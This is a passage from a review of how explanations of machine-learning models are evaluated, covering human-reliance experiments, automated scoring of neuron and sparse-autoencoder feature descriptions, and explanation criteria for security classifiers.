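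These are good reasons to distrust a single run of a deletion test, but they don't rule out testing. Researchers can repeat each prompt to measure random variation, or compare pairs of real records instead of deleting words, as Mayne and colleagues did. The third objection can even support testing. If a model attributes its answer to certain words but gives the same answer without them, that is evidence against the explanation, as Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge. The evidence isn't conclusive, because other words, like the urgent wording in the phishing email, may be enough to produce the same answer once the first ones are removed.

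Herrewijnen and colleagues want explanations to be actionable as well as faithful. They say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and that a faithful one may still be too technical to use. But if the tests of faithfulness are unreliable, it is hard to know which explanations are safe to act on.

They also suggest treating a self-explanation as an argument to evaluate instead of a report on how the model reached its answer, which partly avoids this difficulty. A medical system, for example, could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor, who can check the evidence against the patient's records without knowing how the model works. This would not help an auditor who needs to know whether the model relied on the patient's race, because checking the evidence doesn't show how the model reached its answer.

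The paper presents no experiment of its own. To measure actionability, it suggests comparing people's accuracy, confidence, speed and workload with and without self-explanations, and checking whether the explanations make people less likely to override the model when it is right.

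## Usefulness for decisions

To test whether an explanation is useful, experimenters give people a real task and record how accurate they are, how long they take, and how often they follow the model when it is right and when it is wrong. People who see a model's answer with an explanation often do better than people who get no help, but the answer alone might have helped them just as much. To isolate the effect of the explanation, experimenters have to compare them with people who see the same answer without the explanation.

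### Choosing and repairing a classifier

When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, they tested whether its explanations help people judge a whole model. They trained one classifier on newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism, and another on the same posts after removing many of their quirks, such as words from the headers. They then measured the accuracy of both classifiers on websites about the two subjects.

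| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup test posts | Accuracy on websites |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who chose by accuracy on the test posts would pick the wrong classifier. People recruited online, who weren't machine learning experts, saw both classifiers' explanations of six posts, each up to six words long. Most correctly chose the cleaned classifier. They did better when the six posts covered a wide range of important words than when the researchers picked the posts at random.

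In another experiment, people read explanations of the original classifier and marked words it should not use. Three rounds of this took about 11 minutes in total and removed around 200 words. The retrained classifiers were then much more accurate on the websites.

The best-known experiment used a deliberately bad classifier of wolves and huskies. All the wolves in its 20 training photographs stood in snow and none of the huskies did, so it learned to predict "wolf" whenever a photograph contained snow. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course looked at ten of its predictions, including wrong ones for a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw LIME's explanations, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

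This experiment had no comparison group, so some students might have noticed the snow just by looking at the photographs again. All of the students also saw a bad classifier, so it is unclear whether the explanations would have reduced their trust in a good one.

### Shortcuts that nobody mentioned

The snow is easy to see, and the two mistakes hinted at it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations also reveal shortcuts that people have no reason to suspect. A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. The researchers trained models to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

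One study compared gradient maps for hand X-rays with an ideal map that marks only a tag in the image. The similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.65 when the model relied on the tag and 0.56 when the tag was present but the model ignored it. A bright spot on the tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it. A map can't mark a tag on an X-ray that has none, so a person who doesn't know what to look for may never inspect the right image. The study also tested blur, which none of the attribution methods reliably revealed.

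The researchers then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a model before, and only some knew about the possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
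| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who knew about the shortcuts and used TCAV rejected the faulty model. TCAV measures how strongly a model responds to a concept that the user specifies, so someone has to think of the shortcut before TCAV can test for it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works for unknown shortcuts. That is slightly too harsh, because people who had no hint but saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty model a point below the sound one, while people without explanations rated both the same. *Explainer Divergence Scores*, published the same year, argues that some methods may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts.

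Experienced professionals can also miss faults when they have a tool for examining a model. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, planted faults in a dataset about incomes and gave 11 data scientists a model and either SHAP or a set of charts of each feature's effect. One fault replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, which made the predictions jump at 38. Four of the 11 found it. Only one noticed that the data contained three names for the same kind of employer. Everyone had a tool, so the study can't show how much the tools helped.

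### The same answer with and without an explanation

Most people use a model to decide about a case, such as an email or a loan, rather than to inspect the model. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2020) reviews experiments in which models with explanations improved people's decisions. In every experiment it tabulated, the model alone did better than the person with the model's help. For example, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy alone and 74.6% with help, while the model alone reached 87.0%.

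One experiment used models about as accurate as people, to give explanations a better chance of helping. Participants judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered 20 questions from the law school admission test (LSAT). Each condition had about 100 participants. The comparison group saw the model's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the LSAT.

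On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw LIME's highlights for that answer were right 88%. No kind of explanation, including those written by a person, made people significantly more accurate than the answer and confidence alone did in any of the three tasks.

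The average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, accuracy on the model's mistakes rose by 5% with explanations. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, so they may have learned to rely on the model less.

Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting evidence for the second most likely answer whenever the model was unsure. People then agreed with the model less often on those cases, but they still had to find the right answer themselves, and their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

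### Simplified tasks and stated preferences

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020) tested whether prediction tests and questionnaires, which are cheaper to run than real tasks, give the same results. It used 24 photographs of meals. In the prediction test, 183 people saw a meal's true fat content and predicted whether a simulated AI system would say that fat made up at least a given share of the meal's nutrients. In the real task, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and most of them could see the system's answer.

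The system was wrong a quarter of the time. Its explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

| Result | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified task: correct predictions of the system | 64% | 64% |
| Simplified task: people who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Real task: people who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Real task: correct when the system was right | 78% | 81% |
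| Real task: correct when the system was wrong | 63% | 48% |

In the simplified task, performance did not differ between the list of ingredients and the similar meals, and people preferred the similar meals. In the real task, they preferred the list of ingredients, although they accepted more of the system's mistakes when they used it. The similar meals made some mistakes visible. For example, when the system mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, people could see the error by comparing the pictures.

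Explanations helped in this experiment. People were right 46% of the time without the system, 68% with its answer alone, and 74% with its answer and an explanation. The answer alone accounts for 22 of the 28 points gained, which a comparison of only the first and last figures would not show. Only 19 people saw the answer alone, so the other 6 points are uncertain, although Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

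### Scoring appropriate reliance

Since gains and losses can cancel out, as they did on the beer reviews, researchers score people's responses to right and wrong advice separately. In the usual design, a person gives an answer, sees the model's advice, and then answers again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) counts 20 studies that used this order and four that showed the advice from the start. Two rates, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes, then measure how appropriate the person's reliance is:

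following correct advice = switches to the right answer / cases where the person was wrong at first and the model was right

rejecting wrong advice = right answers kept / cases where the person was right at first and the model was wrong

Both equal 1 for a perfect user. Someone who always follows the model scores 1 on the first rate and 0 on the second.

Suppose an analyst judges 100 emails alone and then sees a classifier's verdicts. Both are right about 60 emails and both are wrong about 10. Only the classifier is right about another 20, and only the analyst is right about the last 10. Only the 30 emails on which they disagree can show whether the verdicts changed the analyst's mind. The table gives invented results for three versions of the tool.

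| What the analyst sees | Follows correct advice | Rejects wrong advice | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | 10 of 20 (0.50) | 8 of 10 (0.80) | 78 |
| Verdict with a persuasive explanation | 14 of 20 (0.70) | 4 of 10 (0.40) | 78 |
| Verdict with an explanation that is easy to check | 14 of 20 (0.70) | 8 of 10 (0.80) | 82 |

With the persuasive explanation, the analyst corrects four more mistakes than with the verdict alone, but also abandons four more correct judgements (six instead of two), so accuracy is the same in both cases.

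Some studies define over-reliance more broadly. *From Text to Trust* (2025) counts every wrong output that the person ends up agreeing with. By this definition, the analyst who sees only the verdict over-relies on 12 of the 20 wrong verdicts. The advice changed the analyst's mind on only two of these, and the analyst would have made the other ten errors anyway. This definition helps because researchers don't have to ask for a first answer, and asking for one can change how people behave. In the apartment experiments of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, for instance, showing people a model's weights stopped being harmful when participants first estimated the price themselves.

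### Averages over many experiments

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies in which people's decisions were either right or wrong. Haag reports the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If that standard deviation is 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

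Two other meta-analyses compare people working with AI against either the person or the AI alone, whichever does better. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covered over 100 experiments. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) uses AI agents to find new studies and add their results to the analysis.

| Comparison | Source | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
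| Answer and explanation against no help | Haag | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Answer and explanation against answer alone | Haag | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Person with AI against the better of the two alone | Vaccaro and colleagues | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Person with AI against the better of the two alone | *AutoAnalysis* | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

Adding an explanation to the answer therefore improves decisions very little on average, and even the estimate of 0.09 may be too high. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the effect was 0.05, which Haag could not distinguish from zero. In those with the highest risk, it was 0.28. Feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples did not differ significantly in their effects. Most of the variation between results came from five unusual ones, so there are probably few large benefits and harms cancelling out in the average.

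The negative figures include experiments without explanations. They don't contradict the first row of the table, because a person can gain from a model's help and still do worse than the model alone, as with the fake hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues found that human–AI combinations gained when people were better than the AI and lost when the AI was better. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that researchers have paid too little attention to what people learn while they work with a model. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every answer whether it was right, which may be one reason their combinations did better than either partner alone.

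### Explanations and sources from language models

Language models usually give reasons for their answers without being asked. These reasons support the answer but may not reflect how the model reached it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested their effect on 308 people. Each person answered eight hard factual questions with help from a fictional assistant that was wrong half the time. The assistant gave its answer alone or with an explanation, links to three sources, or both.

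| Added to the answer | People correct when the assistant was right | People correct when it was wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people follow the assistant more often whether it was right or wrong, while sources improved people's accuracy in both cases. The best format depends on how reliable the assistant is. If it were right 90% of the time and people reacted the same way, their accuracy would be about 74% with both explanations and sources, compared with 69% with sources alone.

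The sources were real and mostly accurate, but 189 of the 308 people never opened one. When the assistant was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. Some of this difference may come from the kind of person who opens sources. When the assistant was wrong, people also took longer on a question if they had sources (1.39 minutes) than if they saw only the answer (0.89 minutes).

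Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it did not. Kim and colleagues did not insert the contradictions themselves, so the three questions may also have differed from the others in other ways.

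*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of evidence and argument separately. An AI assistant that searched the web helped participants check sentences written by another AI system. On the 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident, people were right 69.3% of the time unaided and 73.3% when they saw its search results and selected quotations. No other format significantly improved accuracy. When the assistant's verdict was wrong, showing it alone did not significantly reduce people's accuracy, but showing it with the evidence and reasoning did.

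Once the same pool of participants had gained practice, quoted evidence no longer helped, and the assistant's full output with its confidence made people less accurate than they were unaided. An explanation that helps beginners may therefore need retesting once they have experience.

Other experiments had similar results. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports that written reasoning increased over-reliance in tutoring decisions, while highlighting had no significant effect. *From Text to Trust* found that analyses written by a language model did not significantly change accuracy or reliance when people predicted incomes or reoffending.

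### When an answer is cheap to check

An explanation is most likely to help when it makes checking an answer easier than working it out. Jain and colleagues cite research suggesting that over-reliance is often a rational response to the effort of checking. For example, when a model flags an email as phishing and the explanation is that a link leads somewhere other than the address shown, an analyst can confirm this in seconds. If the explanation is that the wording resembles earlier phishing emails, the analyst has little to check and must either accept the verdict or assess the email from scratch.

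Several of the results above fit this account. Quotations let people compare a claim with its source, and the pictures of similar meals showed the system's confusion over the churros. Only 2% of participants reported using the LSAT arguments to check the model, which Bansal and colleagues attribute to the effort it would have taken. The students in Palod and colleagues' study of false trust mostly had no way to check the answers.

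The check also has to be relevant to the decision. A reader can easily confirm that a bank's notice contains urgent wording, but that doesn't settle whether the notice is phishing. Looking up the sender would be more informative.

People with the right expertise may benefit much more than average from an explanation. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) tested domain experts who received an AI system's predictions with or without heatmaps. In a manufacturing task, the heatmaps cut the experts' median error rate to a fifth of the rate without them. A heatmap shows experts where to look, and they can judge that spot for themselves.

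An explanation's effect can vary even among people doing the same task. Cau and Spano (2025) found that when a model was wrong and had low confidence, explanations of its individual outputs reduced over-reliance among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, but increased it among people who do.

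## Descriptions of features inside neural networks

Researchers explain the parts of a network as well as its outputs, usually with a phrase that states what makes a part active, such as "fires on legal language". A large language model has too many parts for people to describe by hand, so researchers have other language models write the descriptions and score them.

### Neurons and internal features

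A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token. A neuron is a unit that computes one of these numbers, called its activation, and fires when its activation is above zero. Neurons are hard to describe because many fire in several unrelated contexts.

Many researchers therefore describe internal features found by a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead. An SAE is a second network that rewrites a layer's list of numbers, x, as a sum of a few patterns from a large collection:

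fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each pattern dᵢ is a list of numbers as long as x, and fᵢ, the activation of internal feature i, is how much of that pattern the sum contains. Training adjusts every quantity except x to bring the sum close to x, with a penalty on the total activation so that only a few features fire on any token. Researchers hope that each feature will then stand for one idea. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 features for a layer that outputs 2,304 numbers.

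### How a language model scores a description

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced a procedure called simulation:

1. Run a large collection of text through the network and find the passages on which the neuron fires most strongly.
2. Show these passages and the activations to a language model, which writes a short description.
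3. Give only the description to a language model, which predicts the neuron's activation on every token of a set of test passages.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This is the description's score.

OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL, and to score the descriptions. Over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly, according to OpenAI's summary of the work.

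Simulation is expensive because the scorer has to predict a number for every token. In a cheaper test called detection, the scorer only predicts whether the feature fires anywhere in a text. A related test, fuzzing, marks some tokens in each text, and the scorer determines whether they fit the description. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that describing and scoring 1.5 million features with detection and fuzzing would cost about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. All three tests resemble the prediction tests for whole models, except that the scorer predicts the activity of one part instead of the model's output.

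Language models answer detection tests much as people do. In *C²R* (2026), GPT-5-mini's answers matched those of human annotators 97.3% of the time. The choice of texts causes more serious problems.

### An example with ten texts

EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a detection test has ten texts. The feature fires on five, three with "don't stop" and two with "won't stop". The other five are random texts that don't contain "stop". The last column of the table shows the results when five near-misses, such as "the bus stop", replace the random texts.

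| Description | Firing texts accepted | Random texts rejected | Near-misses rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| The word "stop" | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| "Stop" after "don't" | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| "Stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

If descriptions are tested only on texts where the feature fires, "English text" gets a perfect score. Testing on random texts as well shows that this description is wrong, but "the word 'stop'" still gets all ten right, as many as the correct description and two more than the one that is too narrow. With near-misses, "the word 'stop'" gets only five right.

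Random texts rarely contain near-misses. If one text in a thousand has "stop" in some other context, five random texts have about a 0.5% chance of including at least one. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) made this argument in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* about Bills and colleagues' scores, which used five strongly activating passages and five random ones.

Changing the scoring formula doesn't remove the need for harder test texts. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) scores a description by the harmonic mean of the share of firing texts it accepts and the share of other texts it rejects, so a description that fails completely on either group scores 0. With this formula, "the word 'stop'" scores 0 when the other texts are near-misses, but a perfect 1 when they are random. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds harder texts by looking for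 passages where a similar feature fires but the one under test does not.

### Writing new texts

Examples of texts on which a feature fires don't show how often it fails to fire on similar texts. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it fires on texts similar to those that activate it. They gave a language model 15 passages on which a feature fired, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many made the feature fire. They did not give the model a description of the feature, so a poor description could not lower the result.

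Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of their descriptions, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer. The quality of the new texts did not explain these failures. People who did not know where each text came from judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it.

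The way SAEs are trained may be part of the cause, because the penalty on activations can favor SAEs in which a general feature, such as one for mathematics, does not fire when a more specific one, such as one for algebra, does. Larger SAEs had lower average sensitivity. These results exclude features that fired too rarely or stopped firing on shortened versions of their own examples, which together made up about four-fifths of the features in the largest SAEs.

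Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the neuron descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. They had a language model write sentences that fitted each description, and they also collected real text on which each neuron fired. On average, the neurons fired in 64% of the cases that fitted their descriptions, and only 50% of the cases in which they fired fitted the description. One neuron, supposedly for days of the week, fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

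A test that uses only texts written from the description would favour narrow descriptions. Every text written from "'stop' after 'don't'" would activate the example feature, although the description omits "won't". *From Input to Output* (2026) therefore has a language model write, for each description, texts that should activate the feature and near-misses that should not.

### Changing the feature

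A description of what makes a feature fire may reveal nothing about what the feature does. EleutherAI found a feature that fired on various function words and punctuation marks with no clear pattern, but its main effect was to make the model more likely to produce words such as "she" and "her" next.

Experimenters can test such effects by steering, which means adding some of the feature's pattern dᵢ to the layer's numbers while the model writes. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) used steering to show that descriptions based only on activating texts fail to capture a feature's effect on the output. Descriptions based on the words the feature makes more likely captured this effect better, and combining both kinds of information gave the best results on both tests.

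Huang and colleagues used a related intervention on neurons. Suppose a neuron's description is "years", and the model correctly completes "The year after 2023 is". The experimenter replaces the neuron's activation with its value from a prompt containing a different year. If the neuron encodes the year, the answer should change to the year after the one in that other prompt. They found little or no such effect, even for the descriptions with the highest scores. The neuron could still respond to years, as described, if the model spreads the information over so many neurons that changing this one does not control the answer.

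### Whether higher scores go with better steering

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs with better description scores are also more useful for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by the accuracy of a detection test. To measure usefulness, they steered the model towards a concept while it followed an instruction, and another language model gave the text separate ratings from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score was the harmonic mean of these ratings.

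The rank correlation between the sparse autoencoders' (SAEs') interpretability and steering scores was 0.298. In about 65% of pairs, the SAE with the better interpretability score also steered better, compared with 50% expected by chance. The correlation was strongest among the SAEs with the fewest active features (0.54) and absent or slightly negative among those with the most.

Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next word. Steering improved by an average of 52.52% over the best earlier way of choosing features, but the correlation with interpretability fell to about zero. According to their outline of the method, this correlation is between interpretability and the gain from the selection, and SAEs that already steered well may have had less to gain. The first result, that a high description score is a weak guide to how well an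 SAE will steer, is therefore clearer. Steering is only one use of a description, though, and an auditor who wants to know what a model has detected in a text may not need to control the model.

### Sanity checks on scoring rules

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested whether 18 scoring rules penalise bad descriptions. They took the correct labels for a concept and either removed half of the positive labels at random, to imitate a description that is too narrow, or added an equal number of false positive labels, to imitate one that is too broad. A sound rule should give a lower score in both cases.

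Only five rules passed: correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, F1 and intersection over union. A rule that checks only the inputs that activate a neuron failed because it could not detect the extra labels. Correlation passed on a uniform sample of inputs but failed when half of the sample came from the strongest activations, as in the original simulation method. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested how well the rules separated right from wrong descriptions of neurons with known meanings. Correlation scored 0.88 out of a perfect 1 with the full set of inputs and 0.66 with the mixed sample.

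A small uniform sample can miss every text that activates a rare feature. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a feature that fires only on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles. If the sample mentions neither, the description "Socrates" gets every text right by predicting that the feature never fires. The paper proposes showing the scorer three texts with low, medium and high activation and asking it to put them in order, which guessing would get right one time in six. Descriptions of the features that made up the largest share of total activation scored slightly lower than the rest, at 61.8% against 64.1%, so an average over all features can hide weaker descriptions of the ones that matter most.

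### Shortcuts in the scoring data

A scorer might also get a high score without using the description at all. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for clues in the way that public test sets are built, and found three:

- Number of marks: in stored fuzzing tests for 500 features of GPT-2 small, the texts on which the feature did not fire had an average of 3.6 marked tokens, while the others had 1.9. A rule that only counted marks was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of text. The language models that had read the descriptions were right 83.8% of the time.
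- Position: 91.3% of the activating passages had their strongest activation on the middle token. Predicting a 1 there and a 0 everywhere else gave a correlation of 0.732 with the true activations.
- Choice of passages: Bills and colleagues' test sets mix strongly activating passages with random ones. Knowing only the average activation of each passage gave a correlation of 0.288 on 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions.

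Chen gave the counting rule an advantage by supplying the number of marks in the non-firing texts. A version without this information still reached 90.2% on 500 new features, compared with 84.4% for the language models.

These results don't show that the language models used the shortcuts. When Chen gave both kinds of text the same pattern of marks, the counting rule's accuracy fell to chance, but the accuracy of one of the original scorers barely changed when it was rerun on the new texts. Chen also didn't find that the shortcuts changed which features ranked highest, although the test for this missed a shortcut planted on purpose. An accuracy of 84% doesn't by itself show that a description is good, because a rule that ignores the description reaches 97%.

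A simple control is to give the scorer another feature's description. On passages cut at random positions, so that position gave no clue, one commercial model's predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.331 when it was given the right description and 0.013 when given the wrong one. Chen recommends reporting every score alongside that of the best rule that ignores the description.

### Features of random networks

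Another control randomises the network's weights, as in the checks for attribution maps. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights. In many settings, particularly with larger models, descriptions of the SAE features scored about as well as those for trained models. Scores fell close to chance only when each token received a new random embedding every time it appeared.

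The descriptions of features in the random networks may still have been true. If the word "stop" always enters a network as the same list of numbers, even a random network can have a feature that responds to it, and the description "fires on 'stop'" would be accurate. Features of the random networks tended to fire on one or a few tokens, while features in the later layers of trained networks fired on a wider variety. The score did not reflect this difference, so it can't show that a feature represents something the model learned.

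Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and restricted the SAE instead. In one version, each feature's pattern had to stay close to a random starting point. The feature descriptions for this version had an average detection accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. However, this version could still learn when each feature should fire, so it was far from fully random. When the researchers froze the weights that determine when features fire, only about 30% of the descriptions scored above 0.7.

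One study tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on artificial data built from 3,200 known patterns, some much rarer than others. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the patterns, mostly the common ones, although these SAEs accounted for 71% of the variation in the data. Checking that the features an SAE found are well described therefore doesn't show how much it missed.

### How much scores change between runs

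van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied the source of the texts, the random sample drawn from it, the model that wrote the descriptions and the wording of the descriptions. Together, these choices caused more variation in scores than the design of the SAE did, for all four kinds of score and both language models tested. For simulation on the smaller model, the random sample alone accounted for 59% of the variation, and the SAE design for less than 7%.

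Average scores over many features changed little from sample to sample, which hid the problem. But for most kinds of score, the ten highest-scoring features in one sample overlapped with the ten highest in another about as much as chance would predict. Detection was the most stable score overall, and fuzzing was unreliable throughout. Someone choosing a few features to study should therefore score them on several samples first. Repeated scoring will not reveal the shortcuts that Chen found, because a clue present in every sample does not make the scores vary.

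### Scoring features without descriptions

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) proposes removing the written description from the test. It argues that the description adds choices that affect the score, and that people may recognise a pattern they can't easily put into words. In the proposed test, a person or a language model sees five texts and must find the one on which the feature does not fire. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

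The two researchers took the test on 56 features and were right 65% of the time, or 78% when the four other texts came from the strongest activations. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with those of the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5. The test is a good way to compare SAEs, but it evaluates the features rather than explanations of them. It also depends on the choice of texts. Someone could tell a recipe apart from four texts containing "don't stop" or "won't stop" without noticing that the feature ignores "bus stop".

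### Which criteria the scores measure

Simulation, detection and fuzzing measure simulatability for one part of a model. When they include near-misses and new texts, they also test whether the description is faithful to what activates the feature, but not whether it is faithful to the feature's role in the model. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might make the model begin the next word with a capital letter, or help it count sentences. The description "fires on full stops" would get the same score in both cases, and only an intervention could distinguish them.

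The test mostly imposes simplicity, since its instructions usually ask for a description of a sentence or less. A feature with a regular but complicated pattern will therefore score badly even if a longer description would predict it well. Measuring stability requires repeated runs, as van der Ben and colleagues showed. Plausibility does not directly affect the score, which depends on the scorer's predictions and not on any rating of the description. Testing usefulness requires a separate experiment, such as giving people the descriptions and measuring whether they find more of a model's faults.

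## Criteria for explaining security classifiers

Security teams use classifiers to detect malicious apps and documents, network intrusions and flaws in source code. The criteria discussed so far all apply to these classifiers, but their explanations can be harder to take in. The input to a malware detector may be a list of half a million instructions, which a person can't read at a glance like a heatmap of a photograph. Small errors in an explanation can also do more harm. Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2022) point out in *SoK* that a few wrongly marked pixels rarely matter, but one wrongly marked byte or log entry can make an analyst misread an attack.

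Analysts also have little time for each case. Another survey with the short title *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), by Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022), describes the "alert fatigue" of people who investigate large volumes of intrusion alerts every day. Some inputs also come from attackers, who can keep altering a file until the classifier passes it or the explanation points to the wrong part of it.

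### Six criteria

Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, proposed six criteria for explanation methods in this setting:

- Descriptive accuracy: the explanation should do well on the deletion test.
- Descriptive sparsity: most features should have an importance close to zero.
- Completeness: the method should produce a meaningful explanation for every possible input. Other lists call this coverage, and it is unrelated to the earlier meanings of "completeness".
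- Stability: the top features should be the same on every run.
- Efficiency: explanations should arrive without delaying the expert's usual work. There is no fixed time limit.
- Robustness: an attacker should not be able to alter an input so that the explanation no longer reflects the reasons for the output.

Warnecke and colleagues regard accuracy and sparsity as general requirements. They consider the other four especially important in security, where an attacker may look for inputs that mislead, break or slow down the explanation method.

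To measure sparsity, Warnecke and colleagues scale the attribution to lie between −1 and 1 and plot the share of features within a distance r of zero, as r goes from 0 to 1. A larger area under this curve means a sparser explanation. Suppose the scaling divides each number by the largest. The Shapley values of the phishing email (0.40, 0.40, 0.10 and 0) become 1, 1, 0.25 and 0, and the area is 0.44, which is 1 minus their average. An attribution that gave all the credit to one feature would score 0.75, whether that feature was the link or the logo. They therefore require an explanation to be accurate as well as sparse.

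### Six methods on four detectors

They rebuilt four published security systems, all of them neural networks:

| System | What it detects | Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | Android malware | Permissions, function calls, web addresses and other features of an app | 98.0% |
| Mimicus+ | Malicious PDF files | 135 properties, such as the number of fonts | 99.4% |
| DAMD | Android malware | The app's own instructions, up to about 520,000 of them | 94.9% |
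| VulDeePecker | Flaws in C and C++ code | Snippets of 50 tokens | 90.8% |

Three of the six explanation methods (gradients, Integrated Gradients and LRP) use the network's internals. The other three, LIME, SHAP and LEMNA, only query the network with altered copies of the input. LEMNA, which was designed for security, fits a weighted mixture of linear models, whereas LIME fits a single linear model. LEMNA also tends to give neighbouring features similar importance.

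The methods often disagreed. On VulDeePecker, each one picked out a different top ten. The table gives averages over the four systems.

| Method | Area under deletion curve (low is good) | Sparsity (high is good) | Overlap between runs | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.431 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.3 s |
| LRP | 0.454 | 0.873 | 1.000 | 0.05 s |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.353 | 0.2 s |
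| Gradients | 0.600 | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.005 s |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.289 | 180 s |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.279 | 4.8 s |

Warnecke and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients and LRP. These two differed most from the other methods on DAMD, where their areas were about 0.50 and all the others were at least 0.86. Plain gradients did slightly worse than LIME on average, so access to the network doesn't guarantee a good result.

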